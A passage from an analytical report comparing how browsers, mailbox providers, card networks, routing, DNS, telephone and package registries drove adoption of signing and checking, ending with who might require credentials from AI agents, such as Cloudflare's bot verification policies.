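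Google plans to use the same power over authorities to retire a type of key. *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, announces that Chrome intends to stop trusting authorities' ECDSA P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. Sites whose certificates depend on such a key will need new certificates, or Chrome will show their visitors a full-page warning. Google can expect most sites to switch before the deadline, because few can do without Chrome's users. By contrast, if the pump maker alone stopped accepting an old signature algorithm, it would mainly lose honest suppliers.

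### Email authentication

Anyone can write any address in the "From" line of an email, so the impostor in the bearing offer could simply have used the manufacturer's. Three methods let a mailbox provider check it:

- SPF is a public list of the servers that may send mail for a domain.
- DKIM is a digital signature on the message, made with a key that the domain publishes.
- DMARC requires the domain that passed SPF or DKIM to match the one in the "From" line. It also lets the domain's owner ask for messages that fail to go through as usual ("none"), to go to the spam folder ("quarantine") or to be refused ("reject").

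DMARC matters because SPF checks a return address that the reader normally doesn't see. Without DMARC, the impostor could pass SPF by using its own domain in that address and still show the manufacturer's domain in the "From" line.

All three methods were well established by 2023, but many companies hadn't set them up properly. Google explained in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (2023) that attackers could hide among bulk senders who hadn't secured their systems, and that it was sometimes impossible to verify who had sent a message.

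Google first required mail to Gmail addresses to have some form of authentication, and unauthenticated messages fell by 75 per cent, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). In October 2023 it announced stricter rules for anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. Google's *Email sender guidelines* require these bulk senders to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, while other senders need only SPF or DKIM. Bulk senders must also make it easy to unsubscribe. Yahoo introduced similar rules, and Microsoft followed in May 2025 for its consumer mail services, such as Outlook.com.

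The rules took effect in February 2024, and senders who ignored them risked poor delivery or the spam folder. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, the company stepped up enforcement in November 2025 and began rejecting non-compliant messages, either temporarily or permanently. Senders had about two years between the first announcement and these rejections.

Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites Google figures showing that in 2024 Gmail users received 65 per cent fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion, and that 50 per cent more bulk senders followed good security practice. If the 65 per cent and the 265 billion cover the same mail, unauthenticated messages fell from about 408 billion to 143 billion. Valimail, which sells email authentication services, also counted 2.5 million domains that newly published authentication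 or policy records in the first sixty days of the year.

The rule very probably caused much of this, because the increase came right at the deadline and no other large change in email explains it. The domain count is weaker evidence than it looks, since some domains would have adopted in those two months without the rule.

The fall in unauthenticated mail isn't the same as a fall in fraud, however. It combines several changes that have different effects on the person reading the mail:

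- Honest companies that had sent mail without authentication began to authenticate it.
- Some spammers gave up, or Gmail turned their messages away.
- Other spammers set up authentication for domains of their own.

The first change makes the rest of the mail easier to filter. The second removes unwanted messages, but Gmail said in 2023 that it already kept more than 99.9 per cent of spam and malicious mail out of inboxes. The third makes the reader no safer, but it counts equally towards the 65 per cent.

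The DMARC requirement also has a large gap. A bulk sender can meet Google's and Microsoft's rules with the policy "none", which means it isn't asking receivers to block messages that fail the check. If the bearing manufacturer publishes "none", mailbox providers may deliver an impostor's message that uses its domain, although their own spam filters may still catch it. Valimail's 2.5 million domains include any with a new authentication or policy record, so we can't tell from that number how many chose a policy that blocks impostors.

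Companies have an understandable reason to stop at "none". A large company may send mail through its own servers, a payroll firm and several marketing firms. If it asks for rejection before it has set up authentication for all of them, customers will miss genuine invoices. "None" is a sensible first stage because it lets the company collect reports on what would fail. But Google's rule doesn't require the company to go any further.

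### Payment cards

Before the change to chips, a thief who copied the data on a card's magnetic stripe could make a working duplicate, because the stripe holds the same data for every payment. A chip generates a new code each time. Counterfeiting was the main type of card fraud in the United States in 2015, and cost about $3 billion that year.

Chips worked only if the bank put one in the card and the shop had a terminal that could read it. Several other countries had got both sides to move in the 2000s, often with government mandates. In the United States, the card networks did it by changing who paid for fraud. They announced the new rule in 2011 and 2012 and applied it from 1 October 2015. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018), in *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*, explain how it worked (EMV is the chip standard, named after Europay, Mastercard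 and Visa):

| | Shop has no chip terminal | Shop has a chip terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Bank issued a card without a chip | Bank pays | Bank pays |
| Bank issued a chip card | Shop pays | Bank pays |

Banks generally paid for in-person fraud before the change, so only one of the four cases is different, but that was enough to get both banks and shops to act. A bank gained by issuing chip cards even if no shop could read them, because the shops then took over its counterfeit losses. Once customers carried chip cards, each shop gained by installing a terminal that could read them. Neither side had to wait for the other. In the tipping model for credentials, that waiting keeps adoption near zero.

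The new rule did hurt shops that lagged behind. Hayashi and colleagues found that merchants' fraud losses on in-person payments without a PIN rose sixfold as a share of sales. They attribute this mainly to the rule, because total fraud on magnetic-stripe payments hadn't risen.

Some shops had to pay for counterfeit losses even though they had tried to comply. A new terminal needed certification before it could process chip payments, and smaller shops in particular faced long waits. In 2016, Visa stopped banks from passing on counterfeit losses under $25 to shops and limited how many charges they could pass on per account. The networks also gave petrol stations at least five years longer than other shops to comply.

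Chip cards spread quickly by the standards of physical equipment. The number of shop locations that accepted them rose from 392,000 in September 2015 to more than 2.7 million by the end of 2017, according to Visa figures in Dark Reading's *Visa* report. The Kansas City Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, reports that the share of in-person payments made with a chip card at a chip terminal rose from under 5 per cent in 2015 to nearly 90 per cent in 2022 for credit cards and ordinary debit cards.

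### Did counterfeit fraud fall?

Visa's *Chip technology helped reduce counterfeit fraud by 80 percent* (2019) reports the largest drop, but only for merchants that had switched to chips. Across all merchants and card types, the Federal Reserve (2018) found that counterfeit fraud fell from $3.0 billion in 2015 to $2.6 billion in 2016, when chips still accounted for only about a quarter of in-person spending.

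The longer record for debit cards is disappointing. The figures show counterfeit losses in cents per $100 of in-person payments:

| Debit network | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, Mastercard and Discover | 9.0 | 6.6 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Networks that traditionally use a PIN | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

On the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks, counterfeit fraud was as common in 2021 as it had been before the change. The Kansas City Fed's update for 2023 shows only a modest improvement. In France and Australia, the counterfeit fraud rate for all cards in 2021 was about 0.1 cents per $100.

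The Visa and Kansas City Fed figures can both be right. Visa's figure covers only the shops that had switched and ends in 2018, while the Fed's debit figures include every shop and every card with a usable stripe. US chip cards kept their magnetic stripes, and many terminals accept the stripe if the chip doesn't work. A criminal can copy a stripe, put the data on a card with a deliberately damaged chip, and pay by swiping it. The Kansas City Fed suggests that this may partly explain why counterfeits came back after 2017.

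As a rough calculation, if 90 per cent of payments used the chip and none of those were counterfeit, the remaining stripe payments would need a counterfeit rate of about 90 cents per $100 to produce an overall rate of 9 cents. Optional checking has this weakness because an impostor does best to present no credential at all. Western Europe has much less of this problem because nearly all in-person payments there use the chip.

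Fraud with lost and stolen cards on the Visa, Mastercard and Discover debit networks rose from 1.6 cents per $100 in 2015 to 4.8 cents in 2023. A chip shows that a card is genuine, but not that the person holding it is its owner. Many other countries introduced a PIN along with the chip, while these US networks relied on a signature, which they dropped in 2018. Visa's new rule covered only counterfeits, so it gave nobody a reason to add a PIN.

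### Did fraud move online?

Some fraud seems to have moved to remote purchases, where the merchant can't read the card's chip. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, estimate that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Total card fraud rose by about $400 million in the first full year of the new rule.

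But the timing doesn't fit well for debit cards, because their remote fraud rate rose more in the two years before the change than in the two years after. Hayashi (2025) reports in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* that fraud on the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks rose from 14.3 to 16.9 cents per $100 of remote debit payments between 2013 and 2015, then by less than 2 cents over the next two years. As people shopped online more, the value of remote debit payments on these networks also grew, from $360 billion in 2011 to $1.8 trillion in 2021, so fraud in dollars would have grown even at a constant rate.

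In many other countries, remote fraud jumped right after the switch to chip cards. Hayashi offers two reasons why US debit cards may have been different. Criminals could still make money in US shops with copied magnetic stripes and stolen cards, so they had less reason to move online. And by 2015 US companies already had fairly good tools against online fraud, which weren't available to countries that switched in the early 2000s. On this evidence, chips probably moved some fraud online, but the growth of online shopping accounts for much of the increase.

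The losses also moved between the parties. The Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)* report covers all debit fraud, in shops and online:

| | 2011 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud per $100 of payments | 7.8 cents | 17.6 cents |
| Share borne by banks | 59.8% | 28.3% |
| Share borne by merchants | 38.3% | 49.9% |
| Share borne by cardholders | Under 1.8% | 21.8% |

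The 2015 rule explains only part of this, because online fraud, which merchants generally pay for, has also grown a lot. Nobody has fully explained why the cardholders' share rose. That rise should worry anyone who wants to copy the approach for agents, since cardholders can't choose a shop's terminal or decide whether their own card needs a PIN.

### What made the rules work

None of these companies had to persuade most websites, senders or shops that security was worth the money. They controlled something those parties needed, and attached a condition to it:

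| | Browser makers | Mailbox providers | Card networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they controlled | How a site appears to visitors | Delivery to the inbox | Who pays for fraud |
| Cost of complying | Often nothing | Some setup work | New terminals and certification |
| Time for honest parties to adjust | Years between steps | Four months, then 21 more before tougher rejections | Three to four years, with later relief |

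Rivals also acted at about the same time. Firefox and Chrome began to warn about passwords on unencrypted pages in early 2017, Google and Yahoo set similar rules for bulk mail, and four card networks chose the same month for their new liability rules. This protected each of them from losing customers to a more lenient competitor. If only one browser had warned about half the web, it would have looked broken.

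Compliance was cheap for websites and email but not for shops, so it doesn't have to be cheap if the penalty is large enough. A strict rule is easier to defend when it is, though. Shops, by contrast, still paid for fraud after buying the right equipment because certification of their terminals was delayed. A marketplace would penalise honest sellers in the same way if it required credentials from agents before issuers could handle the applications. Whether anyone has enough power over agents to impose such a rule is a separate question.

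### The cheapest proof that passes

Fraudsters can comply with these rules too. An impostor whose domain is one letter away from the manufacturer's can get a free certificate from Let's Encrypt, which checks only that the applicant controls the domain. If the impostor also publishes SPF, DKIM and DMARC records for it, the fraudulent offer will pass the pump maker's email authentication checks. Phishing sites commonly have valid certificates because proving control of a domain is enough to get one. Felt and colleagues point out that HTTPS is meant to stop attackers on the network between a visitor and a site, and does nothing about a dishonest site.

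Stronger proof was available, but the rules didn't require it. Some certificates also confirm that a company exists and owns the domain. When Mirian and colleagues checked, GoDaddy charged $60 a year for a certificate that confirmed only the domain, $103 for one that also covered the organisation and $199 for the most thorough kind. Only about 16 per cent of the smaller sites' certificates were of the two more expensive kinds, while 64 per cent confirmed only the domain. Chrome labelled sites without a certificate "Not secure", but not sites with the cheapest kind. Similarly, a "none" policy meets the mailbox providers' requirements, and a chip card without a PIN met Visa's.

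The wording of a rule therefore matters as much as the enforcer's power. If a marketplace requires only "a valid credential" from every sales agent, most sellers will get the cheapest one that passes, and so will the impostor with the misspelt domain. To keep the impostor out, the marketplace would have to require a credential that ties the domain to a company, which costs more than a free certificate.

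## What happened where data was signed but few parties checked it?

In internet routing, domain names, telephone calls and open-source software packages, signing has mostly spread much further than checking. One party signs in these systems and a different party has to check. No single company can penalise those who go without security, as browser makers, mailbox providers and card networks each could in their own systems. Adoption has depended instead on discounts, official orders and a few large operators.

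### Internet routing

Networks use BGP to announce which blocks of internet addresses they can reach, but BGP doesn't check whether a network is entitled to announce a block. Suppose the pump maker's ordering portal has an address in a block that belongs to its hosting company. If another network announces the same block, by mistake or to steal traffic, some of the portal's visitors will reach that network instead.

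The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) lets the hosting company sign an authorization that names the block and the network allowed to announce it. As Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Next Hop*, explain, a network that checks then puts each announcement into one of three categories:

- **Valid:** it matches an authorization.
- **Invalid:** an authorization covers the block but names another network, or doesn't allow so small a part of the block.
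- **Unknown:** no authorization covers the block.

Networks that check usually reject invalid routes and accept unknown ones. *A first look at common RPKI publication practices* (2025) says that dropping unknown routes is not currently recommended. James Bensley wrote on NANOG, a mailing list for network operators, in 2026 that rejecting them was years away because more than 95 per cent of address blocks would first need an authorization.

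This rule mostly avoids the purchasing agent's problem with unknown suppliers, since a network can start checking without cutting off honest parties that haven't signed. The hosting company's authorization works like the bearing manufacturer's statement that it signs every message, because it makes a rival announcement of that block suspicious even if nobody else has signed anything. But it protects the portal's visitors only if the networks that carry their traffic check it.

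Most routes now have an authorization. APNIC, the registry that hands out internet addresses in the Asia Pacific, reports in *Routing security in APAC* (2026) that 60.3 per cent of IPv4 routes worldwide were valid in February 2026, 37.7 per cent were unknown and 2.0 per cent were invalid. (IPv4 is the older type of address.) The valid share had risen by about six percentage points in a year. By late July, 67 per cent of all address blocks had an authorization, according to data from the network company Hurricane Electric in Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026).

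Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that the share of Chinese routes with an authorization rose from 4 to 81 per cent between April and July 2026, as the national registry published authorizations for the country's big providers. A single signed file grew from 69 entries to 19,975. Signing can spread this fast because one organisation can sign for thousands of address blocks, and few others have to change anything.

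Checking is much less common, although the figures depend on what researchers count:

| What was counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Measurement points behind networks that check (APNIC) | 26.6% |
| Networks protected by their own checks or another network's (Chung) | 13.5% |
| Networks that check for themselves (Chung) | 5.2% |

The last two rows come from *RoVista+* (Chung, 2026), which measured 21,827 networks. Chung's team announced a block of addresses from its own network and controlled the server that published the authorizations for it, so it could give one checking system an authorization that made the announcement invalid while giving all the others a correct one. If a network then stopped reaching the test addresses, some network was rejecting the route. If many networks lost contact at the same moment, a larger network that carried their traffic had probably rejected the route.

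Small networks depend heavily on large ones. Of the 2,942 protected networks, only 1,127 checked routes themselves, so other networks apparently protected the remaining 1,815. In one test, 94 networks lost contact at the same time when the US provider Comcast rejected the route.

### How a few large networks protect the rest

A transit network carries traffic between other networks. When a large one rejects an invalid route, it does not pass the route on, so many other networks never receive it. In an incident that Kentik analysed, an invalid route lost more than half of its reach once two big transit networks, Cogent and Hurricane Electric, stopped accepting it. Kentik estimates that invalid routes spread between a half and two thirds less than they otherwise would. This is far more protection than one would expect when 5.2 per cent of networks check routes themselves.

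Even if a network rejects a bad route, its traffic can still go astray when it passes through a neighbour that accepted the route. Tian and colleagues looked for this by tracing test traffic from 1,811 networks towards blocks of IPv6 addresses (the newer type) with invalid announcements. Fewer than 10 per cent of traces went only towards the invalid origin when a legitimate alternative route existed, compared with about a quarter when there was none.

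Some of those networks may have good reason to accept an invalid route. Many invalid routes come from mistakes in the authorization or from legitimate arrangements that nobody recorded properly, and rejecting them cuts off honest parties. Among invalid routes with no alternative, Tian and colleagues found that those with an innocent explanation reached many more networks than unexplained ones. The Internet Society's *Demystifying RPKI-Invalid Prefixes* counts more than 6,000 invalid routes on any given day, a number that has not meaningfully declined as signing has grown. Kentik reports that a mistake in North Korea's own authorization cut the whole country off from the internet.

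APNIC gives similar reasons for the gap between signing and checking. Signing carries little risk and has good tools, while operators put off checking because they fear dropping customers' traffic. Indonesia, for example, had authorizations for 90.6 per cent of its IPv4 routes by late 2025, but checking stood at just over 22 per cent. Networks that cause trouble also face little public pressure. Huston points out in *Why is Securing the Internet's Routing System so hard?* that most routing incidents are accidents, so others react less aggressively and the responsible network's reputation suffers less.

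Even perfect origin checks would not stop attackers from forging the rest of a route's path. RPKI authorizations specify which network may announce a block of addresses, but not which networks may pass the route along. An attacker can therefore list the authorized network as the origin and itself as the next network in the path, and the route will pass the check. A newer type of record is meant to cover the path, but Ipregistry reports that only 2.54 per cent of networks had published one by July 2026.

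### Government pressure on routing

In 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, proposed rules on routing security. According to SecurityWeek, the nine largest broadband providers would have to file plans covering both signing and checking, and publish quarterly progress reports. Focusing on large providers was sensible because each can protect many smaller networks.

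The results are hard to attribute to government pressure, though. APNIC found checking at 61.3 per cent of measurement points in the region that includes the United States, 35.3 per cent in the region that includes Europe, and 13.2 per cent in its own region. A few large providers could produce this difference by choosing to check, without any rule requiring it. APNIC notes that a country's rate can rise quickly once a few major transit operators start filtering.

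The Dutch government tried to spread RPKI through an agreement that public bodies would adopt it by the end of 2024. Forum Standaardisatie (2025), which promotes open standards in Dutch government, reported that the share of government websites meeting all the agreed web standards, including RPKI, had grown from 50 to 58 per cent. For email, the share rose from 49 to 52 per cent. These figures count only those that met every standard, so the share that met the RPKI requirement was probably higher.

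The state secretary nevertheless told parliament in February 2026 that public bodies were not keeping to the agreements (*Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2026). Forum Standaardisatie (2026) also suspects that some of the growth came from moving government services onto fewer, centralised systems, rather than from persuading suppliers. Its later report on government tenders (2026) found that public buyers asked for just under half of the standards relevant to a purchase, and RPKI was among those they neglected most.

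The Dutch survey also covers only what someone can measure from the public internet. An outsider can easily look up a signed authorization, but finding out whether a network rejects invalid routes takes an experiment like Chung's. A target based on such a survey will therefore tend to reward signing.

### Domain names and registry discounts

The domain name system translates a name such as example.com into an address. DNSSEC adds signatures so that an attacker can't substitute a false address unnoticed. The domain's owner signs its records, and the registry that runs the ending, such as .com, publishes a fingerprint of the owner's key. The root of the system publishes a fingerprint of the registry's key. A resolver, the server that looks up names for users, can follow this chain and refuse an answer whose signature fails. Internet providers run many resolvers, so the owner who signs and the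 company that checks usually have no dealings with each other.

Most domain names remain unsigned more than twenty years after engineers finished the current standard. The Dutch and Swedish registries, which run .nl and .se, got a much larger share of their names signed by giving registrars, the companies that sell names to the public, a small discount on each signed name. In 2017 roughly half the names under these endings were signed, compared with about 1 per cent under .com. A registrar with 100,000 names could sign them all with the same software, so even a small discount per name added up to a worthwhile sum.

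Signing a domain does not ensure that DNSSEC is deployed correctly. In *A Longitudinal, End-to-End View of the DNSSEC Ecosystem* (2017), Chung and other researchers found that 31 per cent of the domains with DNSSEC that they examined lacked a record that resolvers needed to check them. Such a domain is in practice no safer than an unsigned one, although its owner has done most of the work. A registry can avoid this by giving discounts only for names that pass a test. But Le and colleagues, in *Economic Incentives on DNSSEC Deployment* (2018), found that the discounts had raised the number of signed names without ensuring that operators managed their keys as security guidelines recommend. A registry that wants keys replaced on schedule would probably have to make that a condition of the discount as well.

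The discounts also went only to parties that signed. The 2017 study found that 82 per cent of resolvers asked for signatures, but only 12 per cent of those tried to check them. Some resolvers serve millions of people and others hardly anyone, so these figures don't measure the share of users who were protected. They do show that many signatures were sent but never checked. Dutch public buyers haven't made up for this through their purchasing, since Forum Standaardisatie found that they seldom asked for DNSSEC.

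### Telephone calls

A caller can easily make a false number appear on the other person's phone. The American remedy, called STIR/SHAKEN, has telephone companies sign calls for their customers. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) describes how the caller's company attaches a signed statement with the calling number and a grade:

- **A:** the company knows the customer and the customer's right to use the number.
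- **B:** it knows the customer but not the right to the number.
- **C:** it knows only where the call entered its network.

The company that delivers the call then fetches the matching public key and tests the signature.

Congress ordered telephone companies to introduce this on their internet-based networks by 30 June 2021, as the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) recounts, with later dates for some smaller ones. More than five years after the deadline, 45 per cent of calls still arrive without a signature. The figures come from TransNexus, which sells call-signing software and collects data from hundreds of telephone companies:

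| Month | Calls that arrived signed |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 49.3% |
| June 2025 | 40.4% |
| September 2025 | 38% |
| August 2026 | 54.8% |

TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from June 2025* (2025) shows that the share of signed calls was dropping even as the number of companies authorized to sign them reached a record 1,606. Many calls apparently lost their signatures on the way.

A signature travels in a line of data that only internet-based networks can carry. If any company along the route uses older telephone equipment, the signature is lost there, even if the companies at both ends have modern networks. The trade group INCOMPAS (2025) calls this the primary cause of missing signatures. It affects large companies less. TNS (2026), which sells call-protection services, found that about 85 per cent of the seven largest carriers' traffic with other carriers was signed, compared with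 about 20 per cent for smaller carriers.

The law exempts older equipment from signing, which creates a loophole. Telephone companies often choose the cheapest route for a call without considering whether it preserves the signature. TransNexus also suspects that some companies deliberately send calls over old equipment so that nobody can trace the calls to them. They can then claim to sign every call, as the law requires, while the recipient sees no signature. How often this happens is unknown.

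TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that the latest figure, 54.8 per cent, is the highest TransNexus has seen. The recovery began around the time of a new FCC rule, which took effect on 18 September 2025 according to GAO's *Federal Communications Commission* (2025). The rule lets companies hire someone else to do the signing, but each company's own certificate must be used. The rule may have contributed to the recovery, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

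### Why signed robocalls persist

Many unwanted robocalls (automated calls) carry a valid signature. Calls with higher grades were less likely to be robocalls in August 2026, when robocalls made up 1.6 per cent of calls with grade A, 3.8 per cent with grade B and 7.8 per cent with grade C. But among the ten companies whose signed calls included the highest share of robocalls, 71 per cent of signed calls had grade A. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2025* (2025) had put the figure for such companies at 93.4 per cent a year earlier.

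These companies grade their own customers and earn money from the calls. The identity firm Numeracle told the FCC that they are paid for the volume of traffic, not its integrity. A robocaller can also hold a genuine number, so a call can correctly receive grade A and still be unwanted. The bearing manufacturer's customers would have the same problem if a software firm issued a credential to anyone who paid for an agent.

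Signatures are more useful for identifying which company let an illegal call onto the network. ZipDX, a company that analyses illegal calls, told the FCC that the company that originated the call had signed it in about 65 per cent of traced cases. It also found that 25 carriers accounted for 80 per cent of the illegal calls it had examined. Cutting off the worst carriers could therefore stop more of these calls than judging each call separately.

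US law bars telephone companies from accepting calls directly from any company that isn't in an FCC database, which holds more than 11,000 filings. In November 2026 the FCC gave every operator in the country two days to stop accepting calls from eight companies, as Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026) reports. The eight had failed to answer requests to trace illegal calls.

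The rules are weaker for individual calls. The company that delivers a call must check any signature on it, but can generally decide what to do with the result. Of the four events that protect a verifier, American law requires companies to obtain certificates, sign calls and check signatures, but mostly doesn't require them to refuse calls. TransNexus counts the signatures that arrive but doesn't report how many receiving companies check them.

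In May 2026 the FCC proposed requiring companies to block unsigned calls that reach them directly over an internet-based connection, except emergency calls and calls from abroad. Companies also couldn't choose an older route that strips signatures if a modern one was available. The FCC asked whether blocking would encourage dishonest companies to keep their old equipment. The Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN* describes an earlier proposal that would address this by giving companies two years to replace the old equipment or add another form of authentication to it. The blocking rule probably needs a similar requirement to work, because otherwise impostors can still avoid the check by sending calls through the old equipment, where the rule doesn't apply.

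### Software packages

Most software includes packages that strangers wrote and uploaded to a public registry. If an attacker replaces a package with a malicious version, everyone who installs it may run the attacker's code. A package's maintainer can guard against this by signing each release.

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) compared registries with different policies. It measured how many packages had signatures and how many of those signatures were good, meaning that a user could find the key and the signature would pass verification.

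| Registry | Policy | Good signatures, as a share of all signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Docker Hub (packaged applications) | Optional, with a dedicated signing tool | 100% |
| Maven (Java) | Required | 68.5% |
| PyPI (Python) | Discouraged | 50.2% |
| Hugging Face (AI models) | No position | 20.2% |

Because Maven required signatures, almost every package had one, but nearly a third of the signatures failed verification. Some were probably valid at release and failed because their keys later expired. Others couldn't be checked because the public key couldn't be found, and an outsider can't tell whether the maintainer never published it or put it somewhere nobody would look.

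PyPI gave up on PGP signatures in 2023. Schorlemmer and colleagues cite earlier work that found signatures on only about 4 per cent of PyPI projects in 2016. PGP had never offered a reliable way to find a stranger's key, a fault that Hallam-Baker pointed out in *Security Protocol Failures* (2007). A2A's signed Agent Cards have the same fault.

Docker Hub did better because a service connected to the registry manages maintainers' signing materials, though users then have to trust that nobody has broken into the service. The JavaScript registry NPM goes further and signs packages itself. This spares maintainers the work, but users can't rely on the signatures to detect a change made inside the registry. The tradeoff seems worthwhile for most maintainers, since a signature that half of users can't check offers little protection.

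The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the four registries serve different kinds of programmers. But Schorlemmer and colleagues also followed signing over time and found no effect from well-publicised attacks or new security standards. Registry requirements made a difference, and so did signing for the first time, since maintainers who had signed once usually kept signing.

None of these figures shows how many users check signatures. The Maven result suggests that many don't, because users who refused every package with a bad signature would have trouble using much of the registry. Maven's owners can require maintainers to sign by refusing unsigned uploads, but they don't control whether users check the signatures.

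### Discounts, orders and large operators

The different measures had quite different effects on the two sides:

| Measure | Effect on signing | Effect on checking |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts under .nl and .se | Rose to about half of names, compared with 1% under .com | No direct effect, since resolvers received nothing |
| Maven's requirement | Nearly every package signed, though many signatures fail | Left to each user |
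| China's national registry | From 4% to 81% of routes in under four months | None intended |
| US law on telephone calls | 54.8% of calls arrive signed | Companies must check but can usually still deliver the call |
| Filtering by large transit networks | Makes signing more worthwhile | Cuts the spread of invalid routes by half or more |

Only the large transit networks clearly increased checking, and they did so without controlling the whole internet. Each one that began checking protected many smaller networks, which didn't have to install anything. The transit networks are the closest equivalent here to the browser makers, although each can reject a false route only on its own lines, and an attacker may still get around it through other networks.

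The transit networks still needed the signatures. If a hosting company hasn't signed its address block, a false announcement of that block is classified as unknown, and even a careful network will accept it. Easy measures that spread signing are therefore worthwhile, provided that someone later uses the signatures to reject something. A sensible order is to get data signed first, then fix the mistakes that would make honest parties fail the checks, and then have the largest operators start rejecting invalid data. In routing, the second step isn't finished, because 6,000 invalid routes are still in circulation.

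A mandate to check signatures could come next, and it would apply to far fewer parties than a mandate to sign. The FCC's routing proposal named nine broadband providers, whereas a signing rule has to cover every holder of IP addresses. But a checking mandate would also have to require companies to reject what fails the check. If a law only requires phone companies to "verify" signatures, they can remain free to pass along calls whose signatures are invalid.

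If American phone companies had to block every unsigned call today, they would block 45 per cent of all calls, most of them presumably legitimate. The FCC's proposal avoids this by covering only connections where a signature should be present. RPKI similarly distinguishes a route that contradicts a signed statement from one that no signed statement covers.

A regulator would also need to check whether the companies obeyed. Chung's method works because the team could make its own route invalid and see who stopped accepting it. A regulator could similarly place calls with broken signatures and count how many get through. This would measure refusals directly instead of relying on the number of certificates issued.

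## Who is in a position to require credentials from agents?

A company or government can force agents to present credentials only if enough agent traffic passes through it, it can refuse some of that traffic, and it gains more by refusing than it loses. Browser makers eventually met all three conditions with websites, but no company or government clearly meets them with agents yet.

| Candidate | Agent traffic it reaches | What it can refuse | Does it gain by refusing? |
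|---|---|---|---|
| Web infrastructure companies | Visits to their customers' websites | The visit | Only if their customers want fewer unknown agents |
| Card networks | Purchases by card | The payment, or protection in a dispute | Yes if agents cause fraud, but they also want agents' business |
| Makers of agent software | Every channel their agents use | Messages from the other side | Not while few honest parties hold credentials |
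| Large buyers and marketplaces | Their own trade | The deal | Often, since they bear some of the losses |
| Governments | Whatever the law covers | The right to do business | They have no sales to lose, but they act slowly |

### Web infrastructure companies

Cloudflare has the widest reach in published figures. It serves more than a fifth of the web and 36 per cent of the most-visited websites, according to Weiss and colleagues, and it can block an agent before its request reaches the site. In July 2025 it began to block crawlers that collect text for AI training by default on new customers' domains. This default did not target agents that act for a user.

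On 1 July 2026, Cloudflare announced broader rules (Lee and Becker, *Your site, your rules*). It now sorts AI visitors into search, training and agent, and each site's owner can allow a category, block it on pages with advertisements, or block it everywhere. Cloudflare planned to block agents by default on every new site's pages with advertisements from 15 September. Seven weeks after the announcement, it dropped that plan for most new sites, which now start with no such blocks (Lee, *Say it once*). When the new settings arrived, Harper reported that the ones Cloudflare recommends to new sites that carry advertisements still block agents on the pages where the advertisements appear (*Cloudflare Just Gave AI Training Bots the Middle Finger*, 2026).

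Suppose the bearing manufacturer's sales agent visits the pump maker's ordering portal without a signature, and the portal sits behind Cloudflare. Whether the missing signature matters depends on the portal's settings. If the portal blocks agents, a signature wouldn't help, because Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots* policy covers verified agents too. If the portal allows agents, Cloudflare admits verified ones and, according to Lee and Becker, still blocks unverified bots by default. But a site can change its settings, and in the October 2026 test of popular sites, 94 per cent let in a previously unknown bot.

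An agent can also be verified without a signature. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* policy accepts a Web Bot Auth signature, a published list of network addresses with a stable name, or a lookup that ties the address to the operator's domain. Signing is therefore of little use to a company with its own servers. It matters more to a small developer who rents a cloud machine, who may still not get onto Cloudflare's list. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, written when Cloudflare still listed signed agents separately, describes an application process in which Cloudflare required a minimum volume of traffic and removed agents that became inactive. A sales agent that visits a few portals a week might have had too little traffic to qualify. Lee and Becker have since promised to open up the process.

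Cloudflare also judges a bot's conduct, which a signature can't show. A verified bot must follow a site's robots.txt file (a list of what automated visitors may fetch) and keep its request rate reasonable. In 2025 Cloudflare removed the AI search company Perplexity from its list of verified bots. According to PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (2026), Cloudflare had documented undeclared crawlers that used the name of an ordinary browser. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announced a system that keeps checking whether listed bots respect sites' preferences. A misbehaving operator can therefore lose access to many sites at once, a much stronger penalty than any single site could impose.

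The list is less informative about who is behind an agent. Cloudflare labels a bot "intermediary" if many different users can operate it, as with a browsing platform. It is experimenting with an extra line in each request naming the party the platform is acting for. The pump maker would have to trust the platform to fill this in truthfully, and still wouldn't learn whether the manufacturer had authorised the order.

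### Does Cloudflare gain by refusing?

Cloudflare earns its money from site owners, so it gains from refusing agents only when those owners want it to. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* cites figures from the security firm Human Security in which traffic from agents and agentic browsers grew enormously in 2025 but remained a tiny percentage of the total, so a shop that turned away every unsigned agent this year would lose few sales. Chrome could not have blocked unencrypted sites in 2015 with so little disruption.

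Sites that block agents will lose more as agents bring more customers. Galilee, Papper and Galloni point out in *Building an open Agentic Internet*, on Cloudflare's own blog, that an agent has a paying person behind it: "Block it and you block your customer." There is already some evidence of losses from blocking crawlers. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that used robots.txt to block AI crawlers lost about 7 per cent of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

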